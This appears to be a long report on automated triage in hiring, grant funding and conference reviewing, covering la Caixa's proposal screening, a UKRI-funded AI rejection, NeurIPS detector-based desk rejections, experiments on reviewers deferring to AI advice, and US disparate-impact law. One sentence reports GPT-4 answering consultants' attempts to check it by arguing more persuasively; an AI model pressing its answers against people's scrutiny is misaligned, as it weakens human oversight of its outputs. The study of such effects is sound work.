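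These results are impressive, but some of the employers who later hired or rejected these applicants may have used the same software, since the interview platform's clients included more than 60% of the Fortune 100. If so, part of the software's accuracy comes from predicting decisions that its own scores had influenced. The demographic results concern race and gender, so they don't show whether the AI scored second-language speakers or people without degrees more generously.

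The interview format did more harm than the scoring. Recorded interviews cut the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points compared with no interview, while live interviews cut it by 17. Some of the best-qualified applicants dropped out, and women were 5.1 points less likely than men to finish. In a separate experiment, people said they expected more competition in a recorded interview and thought it less fair. An employer that calculates selection rates only from completed interviews would leave out everyone who dropped out, so its figures could look fair even if the recorded interview had driven most outsiders away.

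## What records from funders and conferences show

Research funders and conferences have published much less about automated triage than hiring researchers have. Most funders don't use software for triage, so they have no results to report. The fullest account comes from the "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity whose software helps decide which research proposals reach peer reviewers. The best-documented conference case is a NeurIPS 2026 track that rejected papers partly based on the output of an AI-text detector.

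### How the "la Caixa" Foundation screens proposals

The foundation's main biomedical programme offers grants of up to €1 million for research led from Spain or Portugal, and funds roughly one application in twenty. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that the programme has used since 2023 to pick out proposals too weak to merit a full review. Everyone who wrote the paper works for the foundation or its contractors.

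The system uses three language models designed for biomedical text, all far smaller than a modern chatbot. The foundation trained them on the full text of earlier proposals and their peer-review scores, which range from 1 to 8. Each model sorts a new proposal into a bottom, middle or top class. In 2023, the bottom class covered scores below 5.54 and the top class covered scores above 6.19. The system flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. The foundation leaves out personal and organisational data, although a proposal's text can still contain clues about who wrote it.

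Two people who have served on the programme's selection committees then check each flagged proposal, knowing that the software flagged it. If either has a reasonable doubt, the proposal goes to peer review like any other. The foundation can also rerun the models with one section left out to see what lowered the score. In one example, the score rose when the section on ethical and social issues was left out.

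In 2022, the foundation ran the system alongside its normal process and still sent every proposal to peer review, so the removals in that row of the table are hypothetical. The 2025 figures come from a *Nature* report excerpted in Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*.

| Funding round | Applications | Flagged by the software | Reinstated by people | Removed before peer review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
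| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

The people checking the flags overruled 26% of them in 2022, 36% in 2023 and 38% in 2025, so they weren't just approving the software's recommendations. In 2025, the remaining 638 proposals went to peer review and the foundation funded 34. "la Caixa" Foundation's *34 biomedical research projects with potential social impact receive 26 million* (2025) confirms the numbers of applications and grants.

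### How often the software was wrong

The flags do predict what peer reviewers will think. About 80 proposals a year reach an interview with a selection committee. If the 65 proposals reinstated in 2022 and 2023 had been of average quality, about ten would have got that far. Only one did, and it didn't get a grant.

The trial is the only round in which the outcome of every proposal is known. The software flagged one project that later won funding, and both human checkers agreed with removing it. The programme probably funded around 30 projects that year, so the system would have removed about 3% of the winners. None of the 30 proposals that the checkers reinstated reached the interviews, so the human check saved no winners in this round.

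A quick reading by two experts is evidently not very reliable triage either. The foundation had mixed 13 unflagged proposals in with the flagged ones, and two checkers rejected one of these 13, which later won a grant. In live use, that proposal would have gone straight to peer review.

Full peer review is an imprecise standard for judging the software. In the 2020 round, the average shortlisted proposal moved 3.79 places, out of about 12, between the peer reviewers' ranking and the committee's. Whether a proposal won could easily depend on which group of experts ranked it.

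The trial showed that proposals the scheme removes have some chance of selection, apparently a small one, although the foundation's Bouzón-Arnáiz told *Nature* that they have "no chance of being finally selected". Nobody has been able to measure that chance since 2023, because removed proposals never get a score. The foundation could measure it by having peer reviewers score a random sample of the proposals the scheme would otherwise remove.

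The scheme saves reviewers a modest amount of work. Each proposal normally needs three or four reviews, so removing 76 proposals in 2025 avoided 228 to 304 reviews but required 244 quicker checks. Many of the experts in the trial doubted that this was worth the effort, and some suggested choosing by lottery among the proposals that pass the first screening. The foundation rejected this idea because about 30% of the proposals that reach peer review are still immature.

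### Unusual projects and first-time applicants

According to the *Nature* extracts, the foundation trained its software on successful applications. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues describe better training data, which included low-scoring proposals as well as successful ones. A hiring model that treats everyone recruiters ignored as a failure has no such evidence about the people it rejects.

This advantage may shrink over time. The foundation retrains the models every year, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect the training examples of weak proposals to include those the system has already removed, even though no peer reviewer scored them. If the software wrongly removes an unusual project this year, the retrained models can be more likely to reject similar projects next year.

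The "la Caixa" Foundation warned the human checkers that the software may flag proposals "too special or innovative" compared with earlier ones, and that it was their job to recognise the value of such proposals. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues add that the software may flag a good proposal because its language differs from that of past winners. The checkers rejected two funded projects in the trial, and both were very different from those that usually succeed in the programme. Two projects are too few to establish a pattern, but rejecting them is the kind of error the theory of weak evidence predicts. It is also hard to reconcile with the foundation's *Rules for Participation* for 2025, which encourage unconventional approaches to health problems.

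Before the trial, the foundation checked its past peer reviews for bias by gender and geography, among other things, and found no evidence of any. This check tested the training data, but a model can still treat groups differently after learning from fair scores. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues recommend checking whether the software flags a disproportionate number of projects led by women, but they don't report having done so. They also don't compare first-time applicants with previous ones, or unusual projects with conventional ones.

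Some of the human checkers asked whether the software might discriminate by mother tongue if past reviewers had done so. The foundation's study doesn't answer that question. The programme accepts proposals only in English, and most of its applicants presumably speak Spanish, Portuguese or Catalan, so the models have mainly learned from second-language writing. This training may protect writers of plain, correct English better than training on native speakers' prose would, but it wouldn't necessarily protect those whose English is weaker than other applicants'.

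An ordinary eligibility rule excludes many outsiders before the software processes their applications. It requires project leaders to have finished a doctorate at least seven years earlier and to have the backing of a research organisation. The self-taught engineer meets neither condition, so changing the models would not help her.

### From no appeal to a year's exclusion

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues' major concern was that applicants had no way to contest a removal. They argued that applicants need one because the human check is superficial and the checkers have an incentive to agree with the software. The foundation's rules for 2025 cite their paper but still allow no appeal. Applicants it removed at this stage could apply again the following year.

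“la Caixa” Foundation's *CaixaResearch Health Call* (2026) bars anyone who led a proposal rejected at the content check in the previous round from leading one in the 2027 round. The same applies to the lead researchers at partner organisations. The call page doesn't mention AI, but fundsforNGOs, a site that lists grants, says the previous round's check combined algorithmic analysis with two human evaluators.

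The foundation already excluded people for a year if peer reviewers scored their proposals low, so it may have wanted to treat both groups alike. But a low score reflects full reviews by three or four experts, while in the content check two people look for a reason to doubt the software. A researcher with an unusual project now has more to lose from the mistake the foundation warned its checkers about.

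### A British funding call without a human check

The "la Caixa" scheme guarantees that two people see a proposal before the foundation rejects it. By contrast, AI eliminated half of the applications to a UKRI-funded call for cybersecurity research before any person saw them, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported in September. Ten days later, after a backlash, CRANE, which was running the call, said it would reassess every application, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

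The reassessment could produce unusually good evidence if the new reviewers don't know which applications the AI rejected. CRANE could then count how many of the rejected applications deserve funding and check whether those come disproportionately from small institutions or new applicants.

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) gives an idea of how risky it is to remove half the applications this way. Yusuf had six LLMs score 2,267 recent applications to two of UKRI's research councils. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, scored each application ten times with varied prompts. Its average scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

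If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, then with a correlation of 0.26, rejecting the half of applications that the model scored lowest would eliminate nearly a third of those that reviewers would have put in their top tenth. Rejecting only the bottom fifth would eliminate about 9% of them. Random rejection would eliminate 50% and 20%, so the model is better than chance but a poor basis for rejecting half the applications.

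Human reviewers hardly agree with each other either. The average correlation between two reviewers of the same application was 0.24, compared with 0.19 between the model and one reviewer. On this evidence, the model was only slightly worse than an extra human reviewer. It did much worse against the funding panels, where its correlation with members was 0.14, compared with 0.38 between members. Yusuf concludes that LLMs are too weak to replace experts on panels but might help identify the worst proposals for desk rejection. The models were small and are now outdated, and whatever CRANE used may have been more accurate. The correlations also can't show whether a model's mistakes fall mainly on outsiders.

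### What other funders forbid

CRANE's decision was unusual because most funders prohibit AI in scientific triage, as DORA found in March 2026. The European Research Council (ERC) has some of the clearest rules. Its *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) bars reviewers from having an AI assess a proposal's merit or summarise it to avoid reading it in full. The ban applies even if the model runs on the reviewer's own computer and shares no data. Reviewers may use AI to look up a topic or polish the language of their reports.

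Confidentiality was the main reason for the earliest bans. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Australian Research Council both prohibited reviewers from using generative AI to analyse proposals or write reviews. The NIH worried about where the text of proposals might end up, according to a *Science* article that STM Publishing News republished as *Science funding agencies say no to using AI for peer review*. Confidentiality is a weaker reason for a ban when a funder runs a model on its own machines, but the ERC's other principle, that reviewers may not delegate their judgement, still applies.

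These rules mainly restrict individual reviewers, not the funder, so an applicant who reads that reviewers may not use AI can't conclude that no AI will screen her proposal. The "la Caixa" Foundation uses its own software to recommend which proposals to reject in its biomedical programme, but in a separate healthcare programme it forbids evaluators to write their comments with AI, except for translation or grammar correction.

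Enforcement is also weak. DORA reports that funders trust reviewers to follow the rules. In October 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman asked the European Commission to keep better records of AI use by the outside experts who evaluate projects for EU funding (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use in evaluation*, 2026). Without such records, an applicant could hardly prove that a reviewer had broken the rules.

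Funders use software more freely to choose reviewers. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues list agencies in China, Russia, Canada and Norway that do this. They say the Russian system appears to assign reviewers without human intervention, partly to limit the influence of panel chairs. That could help an applicant whose application a chair would have sent to an unsympathetic colleague, but nobody has published results for outsiders.

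Funders face growing pressure to automate. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that applications to 12 funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to figures from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI). RoRI has also helped funders plan their use of AI through its *GRAIL* project. Funders including "la Caixa" took part in twelve workshops between 2023 and 2025, and RoRI published a handbook of advice and case studies.

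Some universities are trying out AI in funding decisions too. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes the lab's attempt to use AI in its grantmaking. It also discusses the burden of open competitions, which can attract more than 100 proposals for every award.

Imperial College London has used AI to look for researchers rather than screen them out. Its tool searches for climate research that is close to commercial use, and the college then offers the scientists money. Joanna Sadler, a chemist at the University of Edinburgh, received an unexpected offer of £35,000 this way. *AI enters the grant game, picking winners*, a report in *Science*, says that some researchers think such tools could help people who are hesitant to seek commercial opportunities, while others fear bias. A tool like this can find scientists who would never have applied, but it probably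 won't find people like the engineer unless their work already appears where it searches.

### The NeurIPS position paper track

Conferences have begun to check whether applicants wrote the text themselves, which funders mostly do not do. NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. In 2026, the track required authors to write their papers substantially themselves and allowed AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes to the main text". Authors also had to declare how they had used AI.

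In a blog post, the track's chairs explain how they enforced the rule (NeurIPS, 2026). They ran the 969 submissions through Pangram, which splits a paper into passages of 250 to 350 words and flags each one it rates as more than 75% likely to contain AI-generated text. A paper's score is the share of its passages that Pangram flags. A score of 100% means that every passage seemed to contain some AI-generated text, not that AI wrote every word. In the first run, 273 papers (28.2%) scored 100%.

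The chairs found this surprisingly high and carried out several checks. They ran Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference on similar subjects, which predated ChatGPT, and none scored 50% or more. They also switched to passages of about 100 words, so that one AI-written sentence would affect the scoring of less surrounding text. The share of submissions scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The change also made Pangram miss more AI-written text, and only seven of ten papers the chairs generated with ChatGPT reached 90%.

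Finally, they took ten 100-word passages from the 2022 papers and had GPT-5.5 alter them in twelve ways, from proofreading to writing a new passage. Pangram flagged the uses that clearly broke the rule and none of the ones it allowed. It also never flagged passages where AI had written the last 20% or less.

The chairs combined the scores with other information to decide each paper's fate.

| Pangram score | Additional condition | Papers | Decision |
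| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 90% | None | 77 | Rejected without appeal |
| At least 80% | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them above 80%, or had another paper desk-rejected | 79 | Rejected without appeal |
| At least 50% | The authors said they had not used AI, or made no declaration | 22 | Rejected without appeal |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Asked for evidence |

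In total, the chairs desk-rejected 178 papers (18.4%) and asked the authors of another 123 (12.7%) for evidence.

### Who could appeal

Accounts of the case disagree about whether authors could appeal, because the answer differed between two groups. The 178 rejections were final "under standard circumstances". The chairs would also reject the other 123 papers unless their authors showed by 15 June 2026 that they had followed the rule.

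To do so, they had to share an online version history that included a draft from before they used AI, one from just after the heaviest AI edits, and the final text. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that a person had checked its changes. The chairs said they might consider well-justified alternatives. An author who wrote in an online editor could meet these demands fairly easily, but one who drafted offline in her first language, or kept only the latest file, would find it much harder, even if every idea was hers.

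Neither the chairs' post nor the NeurIPS (2026) newsletter for June gives the number of successful appeals or breaks down the decisions by authors' language or country, so we cannot tell whether the policy affected second-language writers more than others. These writers had a particular reason to worry about what the policy allowed, because the chairs classed translation by an LLM as only borderline permissible.

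The chairs argue that polished AI text can depart from what the authors meant, leaving reviewers to check it. Since responsible and irresponsible users often produce papers that look the same, the chairs think heavy users of AI should bear the burden of proof. They also say they set the thresholds to minimise false positives, and Pangram's low false positive rates in other tests support this.

The case against the chairs is that they may have treated the detector's scores as stronger evidence than they were. They found no false positives in 159 papers, but the true rate could still be almost 2%, which could mean about a dozen wrong flags among several hundred honest authors. They report that check only for Pangram's default settings, not for the shorter passages they used to make decisions. Their tests of permitted editing used ten original passages and one LLM. None of this suggests that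 many of the 178 rejections were mistakes, especially since most required scores of at least 80%. But the chairs didn't test the detector on text known to come from second-language writers, who were the most likely to be harmed if it was wrong.

The chairs presumably set a lower threshold for authors who denied using AI to catch people who lied, but it could also penalize honest authors. An author who truthfully said she had used no AI would lose her right to appeal if Pangram wrongly gave her paper a score of 60%. If she had declared some AI use, that score alone would not have led to a rejection.

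### Solo authors and detector scores

The rule about solo papers matters to outsiders because someone without a laboratory or colleagues is more likely to write alone. The rule didn't apply to an author with only one solo paper, but an author with two could lose the right to appeal at a score where a team could still provide evidence.

The chairs of a 2026 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, found some support for treating such papers with suspicion. When they applied the same method to all their submissions, solo papers had noticeably higher AI scores than the average, as did papers by people who were first author on more than one submission. Solo papers grew from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% (roughly 200 of 801) in 2026.

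Solo papers may get higher scores because more of them contain LLM-written text, so the scores don't show that the detector is biased against people who write alone. An LLM can draft text and run experiments that would once have required a co-author, so people who use one heavily may be more likely to submit alone. To test for bias, the chairs would have to compare how often Pangram flags solo and team papers that people certainly wrote themselves, such as ones from before ChatGPT.

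It also doesn't show that solo authors broke any rules or did poor work. If they do use AI more often, a flag on a solo paper is more likely to be correct, which is a statistical argument for the NeurIPS rule. An employer could make the same argument for distrusting applicants without degrees. The argument holds on average, but an honest solo author is still put at a disadvantage by what other solo authors do.

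The workshop's chairs used the detector more cautiously than NeurIPS did. They used high scores for abstracts and a search for invented references to choose which papers to examine themselves. They then desk-rejected only those with incomprehensible abstracts or egregiously fabricated references, 59 out of 801. A solo author whose paper Pangram wrongly flagged could therefore avoid desk rejection with a clear abstract and real references.

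Some of the workshop's reviewers also used AI. Twenty-four heavily AI-written papers each received one review that Pangram classified as human and one that it classified as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher on average. If AI reviewers rate AI prose this much higher than human reviewers do, an author who writes without AI is at a disadvantage whenever a reviewer secretly has AI write the review. However, the number of papers is small, and reviewers who delegate to AI may be more generous in general.

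### What journals disclose

Journals have published less than either "la Caixa" or NeurIPS. They and their suppliers mostly list what their software checks. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues describe three examples. AIRA, a tool used by the publisher Frontiers, helps editors assess language quality, plagiarism, the integrity of figures and conflicts of interest before peer review. Editorial Manager, which journals use to handle submissions, offers checks on figures and "research quality". ScholarOne, a competing system, checks for unusual behaviour that might lead to a retraction.

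The labels can be misleading. Editorial Manager's check on research quality looks for things like a statement about funding or where to find the data. A first-time author might not know to include these, but she can add them in minutes if the journal asks. AIRA's language check is a bigger concern for second-language writers. An editor could use it to offer help with the English or to justify a desk rejection, and the list of features doesn't show which is more common.

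In all these systems, an editor makes the final decision, as the human checkers do at "la Caixa". Unlike the journals, the foundation has published how many proposals its software flagged and how many of those its checkers reinstated. A journal could do the same for manuscripts, with separate figures for authors in countries where English is less widely spoken and for those without a university affiliation.

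## Experiments on people who review AI recommendations

The usual safeguard against a bad screening tool is human review, in which a person with the authority and information to overrule the tool examines the application. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. At "la Caixa", the people who checked the proposals the software had flagged reinstated between a quarter and two-fifths of them. But a reviewer can also open a file and repeat the tool's decision, and experiments suggest that this is common.

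### Following a biased recommendation

Wilson and colleagues had 528 people in the US screen applicants for 16 jobs. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two applicants were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and other volunteers had rated the work histories of all four as about equally good. The fifth résumé described experience for a different job, so anyone who avoided it had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other.

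Participants screened the first set of applicants without help. In later rounds they saw recommendations that the researchers had set but presented as coming from an AI. Neutral advice recommended one applicant from each group, and severely biased advice recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. Moderately biased advice favoured white applicants as often as three real language models did, or reversed that preference. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner.

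| Advice | How often the advice favoured white applicants | How often participants chose mostly white applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias for white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and followed the severe bias about 90% of the time, or about 85% for low-status jobs. Hiring experience made no detectable difference, and even people who rated the advice as poor often followed it. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the roughly 10% of cases in which participants didn't follow the severe bias suggest that awareness of bias isn't strong enough to cancel it.

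Little reduced the effect. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status made choices that went against racial stereotypes about 13% more often. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and the change wasn't limited to rounds with biased advice, so it doesn't show that the test helped people resist the AI's advice.

The experiment makes following the AI look worse than it was. With four equally good applicants for three places, following a recommendation is a harmless way to break a tie, at least for a participant who sees only one set of résumés. The results can't show whether people would let an AI reject someone who was clearly better. But the researchers dropped the 15% of rounds in which participants chose the unqualified fifth applicant, so the remaining data probably make the reviewers look better than they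 were.

The participants were also members of the public. Professionals may do better, but *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* cites research in which experienced recruiters who were sceptical of AI could still accept inconsistent advice. The bias in this experiment was racial, which many people know to look for. Bias against applicants without degrees may be harder to notice, because a missing degree looks like a legitimate reason to mark someone down.

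### Whether written reasons help

Many tools now give reasons for their recommendations, which should in theory help reviewers spot mistakes. MIT Solve, which runs funding competitions for social ventures, tested this with researchers from Harvard Business School and elsewhere (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025, *The Narrative AI Advantage*). The 228 screeners were 72 staff, judges and others connected with Solve, and 156 students and recent graduates. They passed or failed real proposals from a 2024 health competition, with two and a half minutes for each.

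GPT-4 had already assessed the same 48 proposals on five criteria. Three were factual, such as whether the project had at least a prototype, and two required judgement, such as whether the proposal was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. Screeners saw no advice from GPT-4, only its verdicts, or its verdicts with written reasons.

| | No advice | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
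| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of proposals passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Agreement with GPT-4 | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Passed despite GPT-4 failing them on facts | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Passed despite GPT-4 failing them on judgement | 76% | 56% | 45% |

GPT-4 passed only 42% of the proposals, so agreeing with it mostly meant rejecting more of them. The written reasons increased its influence only when it rejected a proposal on a matter of judgement, presumably where unusual projects are most at risk. Experts and students responded similarly.

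The reasons increased agreement without improving decisions. Lane and colleagues compared the screeners' choices with ratings from outside judges and found that people who saw only the verdicts picked better proposals than people who also saw reasons or who screened unaided. The results differ slightly between versions of the paper. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, write that both kinds of advice beat unaided screening, whereas in a newer version quoted by Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only the verdicts without reasons led to an improvement. In all versions, adding reasons brought no benefit over the verdict alone.

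Seeing GPT-4's reasons did the most harm when it had wrongly failed a good proposal. Screeners who saw only the verdict overruled these failures 80% of the time, but those who also saw the reasons did so 40% of the time, according to Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. GPT-4 failed only 28 proposals in total, so these percentages must depend on a small number of good ones. The researchers also warn that written reasons may lead people to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential. An unconventional proposal needn't come from an outsider, but this warning is closer to the engineer's situation than a test of race is.

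The most likely explanation is that people read the AI's reasons instead of checking the proposal. In an eye-tracking study of staff rotas, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations drew users' attention away from the rota they were judging, although users didn't accept more of the advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations somewhat increased reliance on an AI's predictions but made no substantial difference to accuracy. Questioning the AI may not help either. In a study of 72 consultants described by MIT Sloan, GPT-4 responded to attempts to check its answers by arguing for them more persuasively.

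Explanations can still be useful if they show what is wrong with a recommendation. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, gave people an AI's predictions about which borrowers would fail to repay a loan. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants overruled it more often. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. A recruiter who learns that a tool took off ten points for a missing degree could decide that the degree doesn't matter, provided her employer doesn't reward her for ignoring such explanations.

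### Green's critique of oversight rules

If reviewers tend to defer to the tool, a rule that requires human review could make things worse. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people can't reliably do what the policies ask. The rules then make a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt. They also let the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility, because an employee approved each decision. For example, if a recruiter with 300 files to review in a morning approves the tool's rejection of an engineer, the vendor can say that its tool only gave advice, while the employer can point to the recruiter's decision.

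Green would put the burden on institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. This would suit a public research funder. A private employer has no obvious equivalent to democratic approval, though it could test its reviewers and publish the results. In Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, Wilson and her colleagues also look beyond the individual reviewer. They call for regulation that covers unintentional harms and for financial support for impact assessments.

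The main reply to Green is that human review can work when people have enough time, their own information and the authority to disagree. Green concedes that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The Solve screeners also caught most of GPT-4's bad rejections when it gave no reasons. Some reviewers defer too little. MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, describes fact-checkers who overruled a very confident AI so often that they did worse than the AI would have done alone.

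So people don't always defer to AI recommendations, and the disagreement is mostly about whether organisations will provide the right conditions. Time is the most obvious problem, since employers buy screening tools to save it. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green says that overseers have many cases and tight schedules.

Reviewers also need information that the tool's score doesn't already reflect. *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026) reports that MIT researchers found a stronger AI can make joint decisions worse when people mistake repeated evidence for an independent second opinion. Suppose a recruiter doubts the engineer because she has no degree, then sees that the tool gave her a low score. If the score is low because of the missing degree, he counts the same reason twice when he treats the score as a second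 reason to reject her. He would learn something new from a work sample or a short phone call.

Several Solve screeners suggested forming their own opinion before seeing the AI's, which should at least stop the AI's verdict from influencing their first reading. Lane and colleagues like the idea but didn't test it, and they warn that it could take more time and effort. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested a related design, in which the software listed evidence for and against each option but recommended nothing. Decisions did not improve significantly, and users paid limited attention to the evidence. Withholding the recommendation evidently isn't enough if people have no reason to look closely at the evidence.

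That reason gets weaker as tools improve. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's argument that more reliable AI makes its overseers harder and more expensive to motivate. If a tool is wrong about one rejection in 50, a conscientious reviewer will usually find no mistake. Authority matters for a similar reason. A recruiter who reinstates the engineer may have to defend the choice if she does badly, but nobody will ask him about a good applicant he never interviewed.

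### Rejected applications that nobody reads

In these experiments, people saw the applications that the AI recommended rejecting. But many employers have people review only the shortlist, so even a perfect reviewer can't help an outsider whom the tool has already removed.

MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* describes a tool that Solve used in 2025 to screen more than 2,900 applications, which would have taken over 190 hours by hand. The tool halved the screening time while maintaining quality. But in *The Future of Grant-Making*, Wagh and Hanna, two of Solve's staff, say that AI advice didn't significantly speed up the review of individual applications in the experiment. The time saved therefore probably came from having people read fewer applications, or less of each one.

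Wagh and Hanna recommend that funders let AI check the factual criteria first, where they say it was most reliable, and have people judge the rest. Yet screeners without AI advice passed 41% of the proposals that GPT-4 failed on those criteria. Some of those screeners were probably too lenient, but if the AI makes the first cut alone, nobody will find out which of its rejections were mistakes.

To see how much the stage matters, suppose 2,400 people apply for a job, 240 of them outsiders. A tenth of each group is strong, which makes 216 strong insiders and 24 strong outsiders. The tool shortlists 240 people, including half of the strong insiders but only a quarter of the strong outsiders. The shortlist has 12 outsiders on it, six of them strong. A recruiter who spends two minutes on each file has these options:

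| Files the recruiter reads | Number | Hours | Strong outsiders among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The shortlist | 240 | 8 | 6 |
| The shortlist and a random tenth of the rejections | 456 | 15.2 | About 8 |
| The shortlist and every rejected outsider | 468 | 15.6 | 24 |
| Every application | 2,400 | 80 | 24 |

Reading the rejected outsiders takes less than a fifth of the time needed to read everything, and it gives all 24 strong outsiders a chance, though the recruiter won't recognise all of them. If he saw only the tool's verdicts, he would reinstate about 14 of the 18 strong outsiders it had rejected, assuming he overruled its mistakes as often as the Solve screeners did. If he also saw its reasons, he would reinstate about seven on the same assumption.

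This works only if the employer can tell who the outsiders are. Software can easily find applicants with no degree or an eight-month gap, but an unusual writing style is much harder to define.

### What a useful review needs

Random checks of rejected files find few strong applicants, but they help estimate how often the tool wrongly rejects people. In the example, a random tenth of the rejections includes about 23 outsiders, of whom about two are strong. Each strong outsider in the sample represents ten among all the rejections, so finding one more or one fewer changes the estimated total of about 20 by ten. An employer should therefore check a larger share of the rejected outsiders or combine the results of several hiring rounds.

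The person doing the checks shouldn't know what the tool decided. The employer can mix rejected files with shortlisted ones and hide the scores. At "la Caixa", by contrast, the checkers know that the software has flagged a proposal. The Solve results suggest that this knowledge matters. Among proposals that GPT-4 failed on judgement, the pass rate fell from 76% to 56% when reviewers saw its verdict without an explanation.

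Employers and funders should also log every override, along with the reviewer's opinion before seeing the score and the time spent on the application. The override rate is hard to interpret alone, because a reviewer who never disagrees may have an excellent tool or may not be reading the applications, and one who often disagrees may be reinstating weak ones, as the "la Caixa" checkers mostly seem to have done. It helps to track what happens to reinstated applicants. An employer could also plant a few test applications with deliberately wrong recommendations, which would show whether reviewers notice mistakes and give them a reason to keep looking.

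Finally, the employer needs to calculate the tool's error rate separately for outsiders. In the example, the tool rejects 126 of the 240 strong applicants, or 52.5%. It rejects 50% of strong insiders and 75% of strong outsiders, but the overall rate is close to the insider rate because insiders make up most of the pool. An employer who looked only at the overall rate would probably miss the difference.

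## Discrimination law and compulsory bias audits

Employers have little legal reason to work out how often a tool wrongly rejects outsiders. Discrimination law protects people on the basis of characteristics such as race, sex, age and national origin, so an applicant without a degree can challenge a degree filter only if it disadvantages a protected group they belong to. New York City makes employers publish audits of some screening tools, but the audits cover only race and sex.

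### Disparate impact

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination in hiring. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but excludes one protected group more than another without good reason, whatever the employer intended. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and other laws cover disability and age (40 and over).

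The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A North Carolina power company required a high-school diploma for its better jobs. In the state, 12% of Black men and 34% of white men had finished high school, a ratio of 0.35. Employees without diplomas were already doing the work well. The Court ruled against the company without requiring proof that it meant to discriminate.

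A case today has up to three stages. Suppose a software company rejects everyone without a degree, and that 70% of its American-born applicants have one, compared with 45% of those born in Mexico. A rejected Mexican applicant first has to show that this particular rule causes a significant disparity, and a ratio of 0.64 among enough applicants would probably do. The company must then show that the degree is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if it succeeds, the applicant can win by pointing to an alternative, such as a coding test, that would serve the company as well with less disparity and that it refuses to adopt. (In age cases, employers have an easier defence.)

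The third stage could count for or against a screening tool. In the study by Li and colleagues, the conventional model selected a lower share of Black and Hispanic applicants than recruiters did, while the exploration model selected a higher share, even when it had no data on race. An applicant could cite the exploration model as the less discriminatory alternative if it found good employees about as often.

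### Federal enforcement since 2025

The federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that in January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, withdrew guidance on how the law applies to hiring algorithms, and that in April President Trump's Executive Order 14281 made it policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability and told agencies to give enforcement low priority. The EEOC has since revoked its guidance on arrest and conviction records (Law360, *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*), which are among the most common subjects of negative filters.

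Applicants can still sue for disparate impact under Title VII, because an executive order can't repeal a statute, but they can't expect the EEOC to investigate the algorithm for them. The order may have changed less than it seems, because the EEOC had never sued an employer over AI even before it, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The agency did sue a tutoring company in 2022 over software that rejected older applicants, but that software used a simple age cutoff rather than AI.

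Title VII doesn't cover the engineer's paper or her grant proposal, since neither is a job application. Title VI, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes, might apply to some decisions about them. But in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations.

### Language, accent and foreign education

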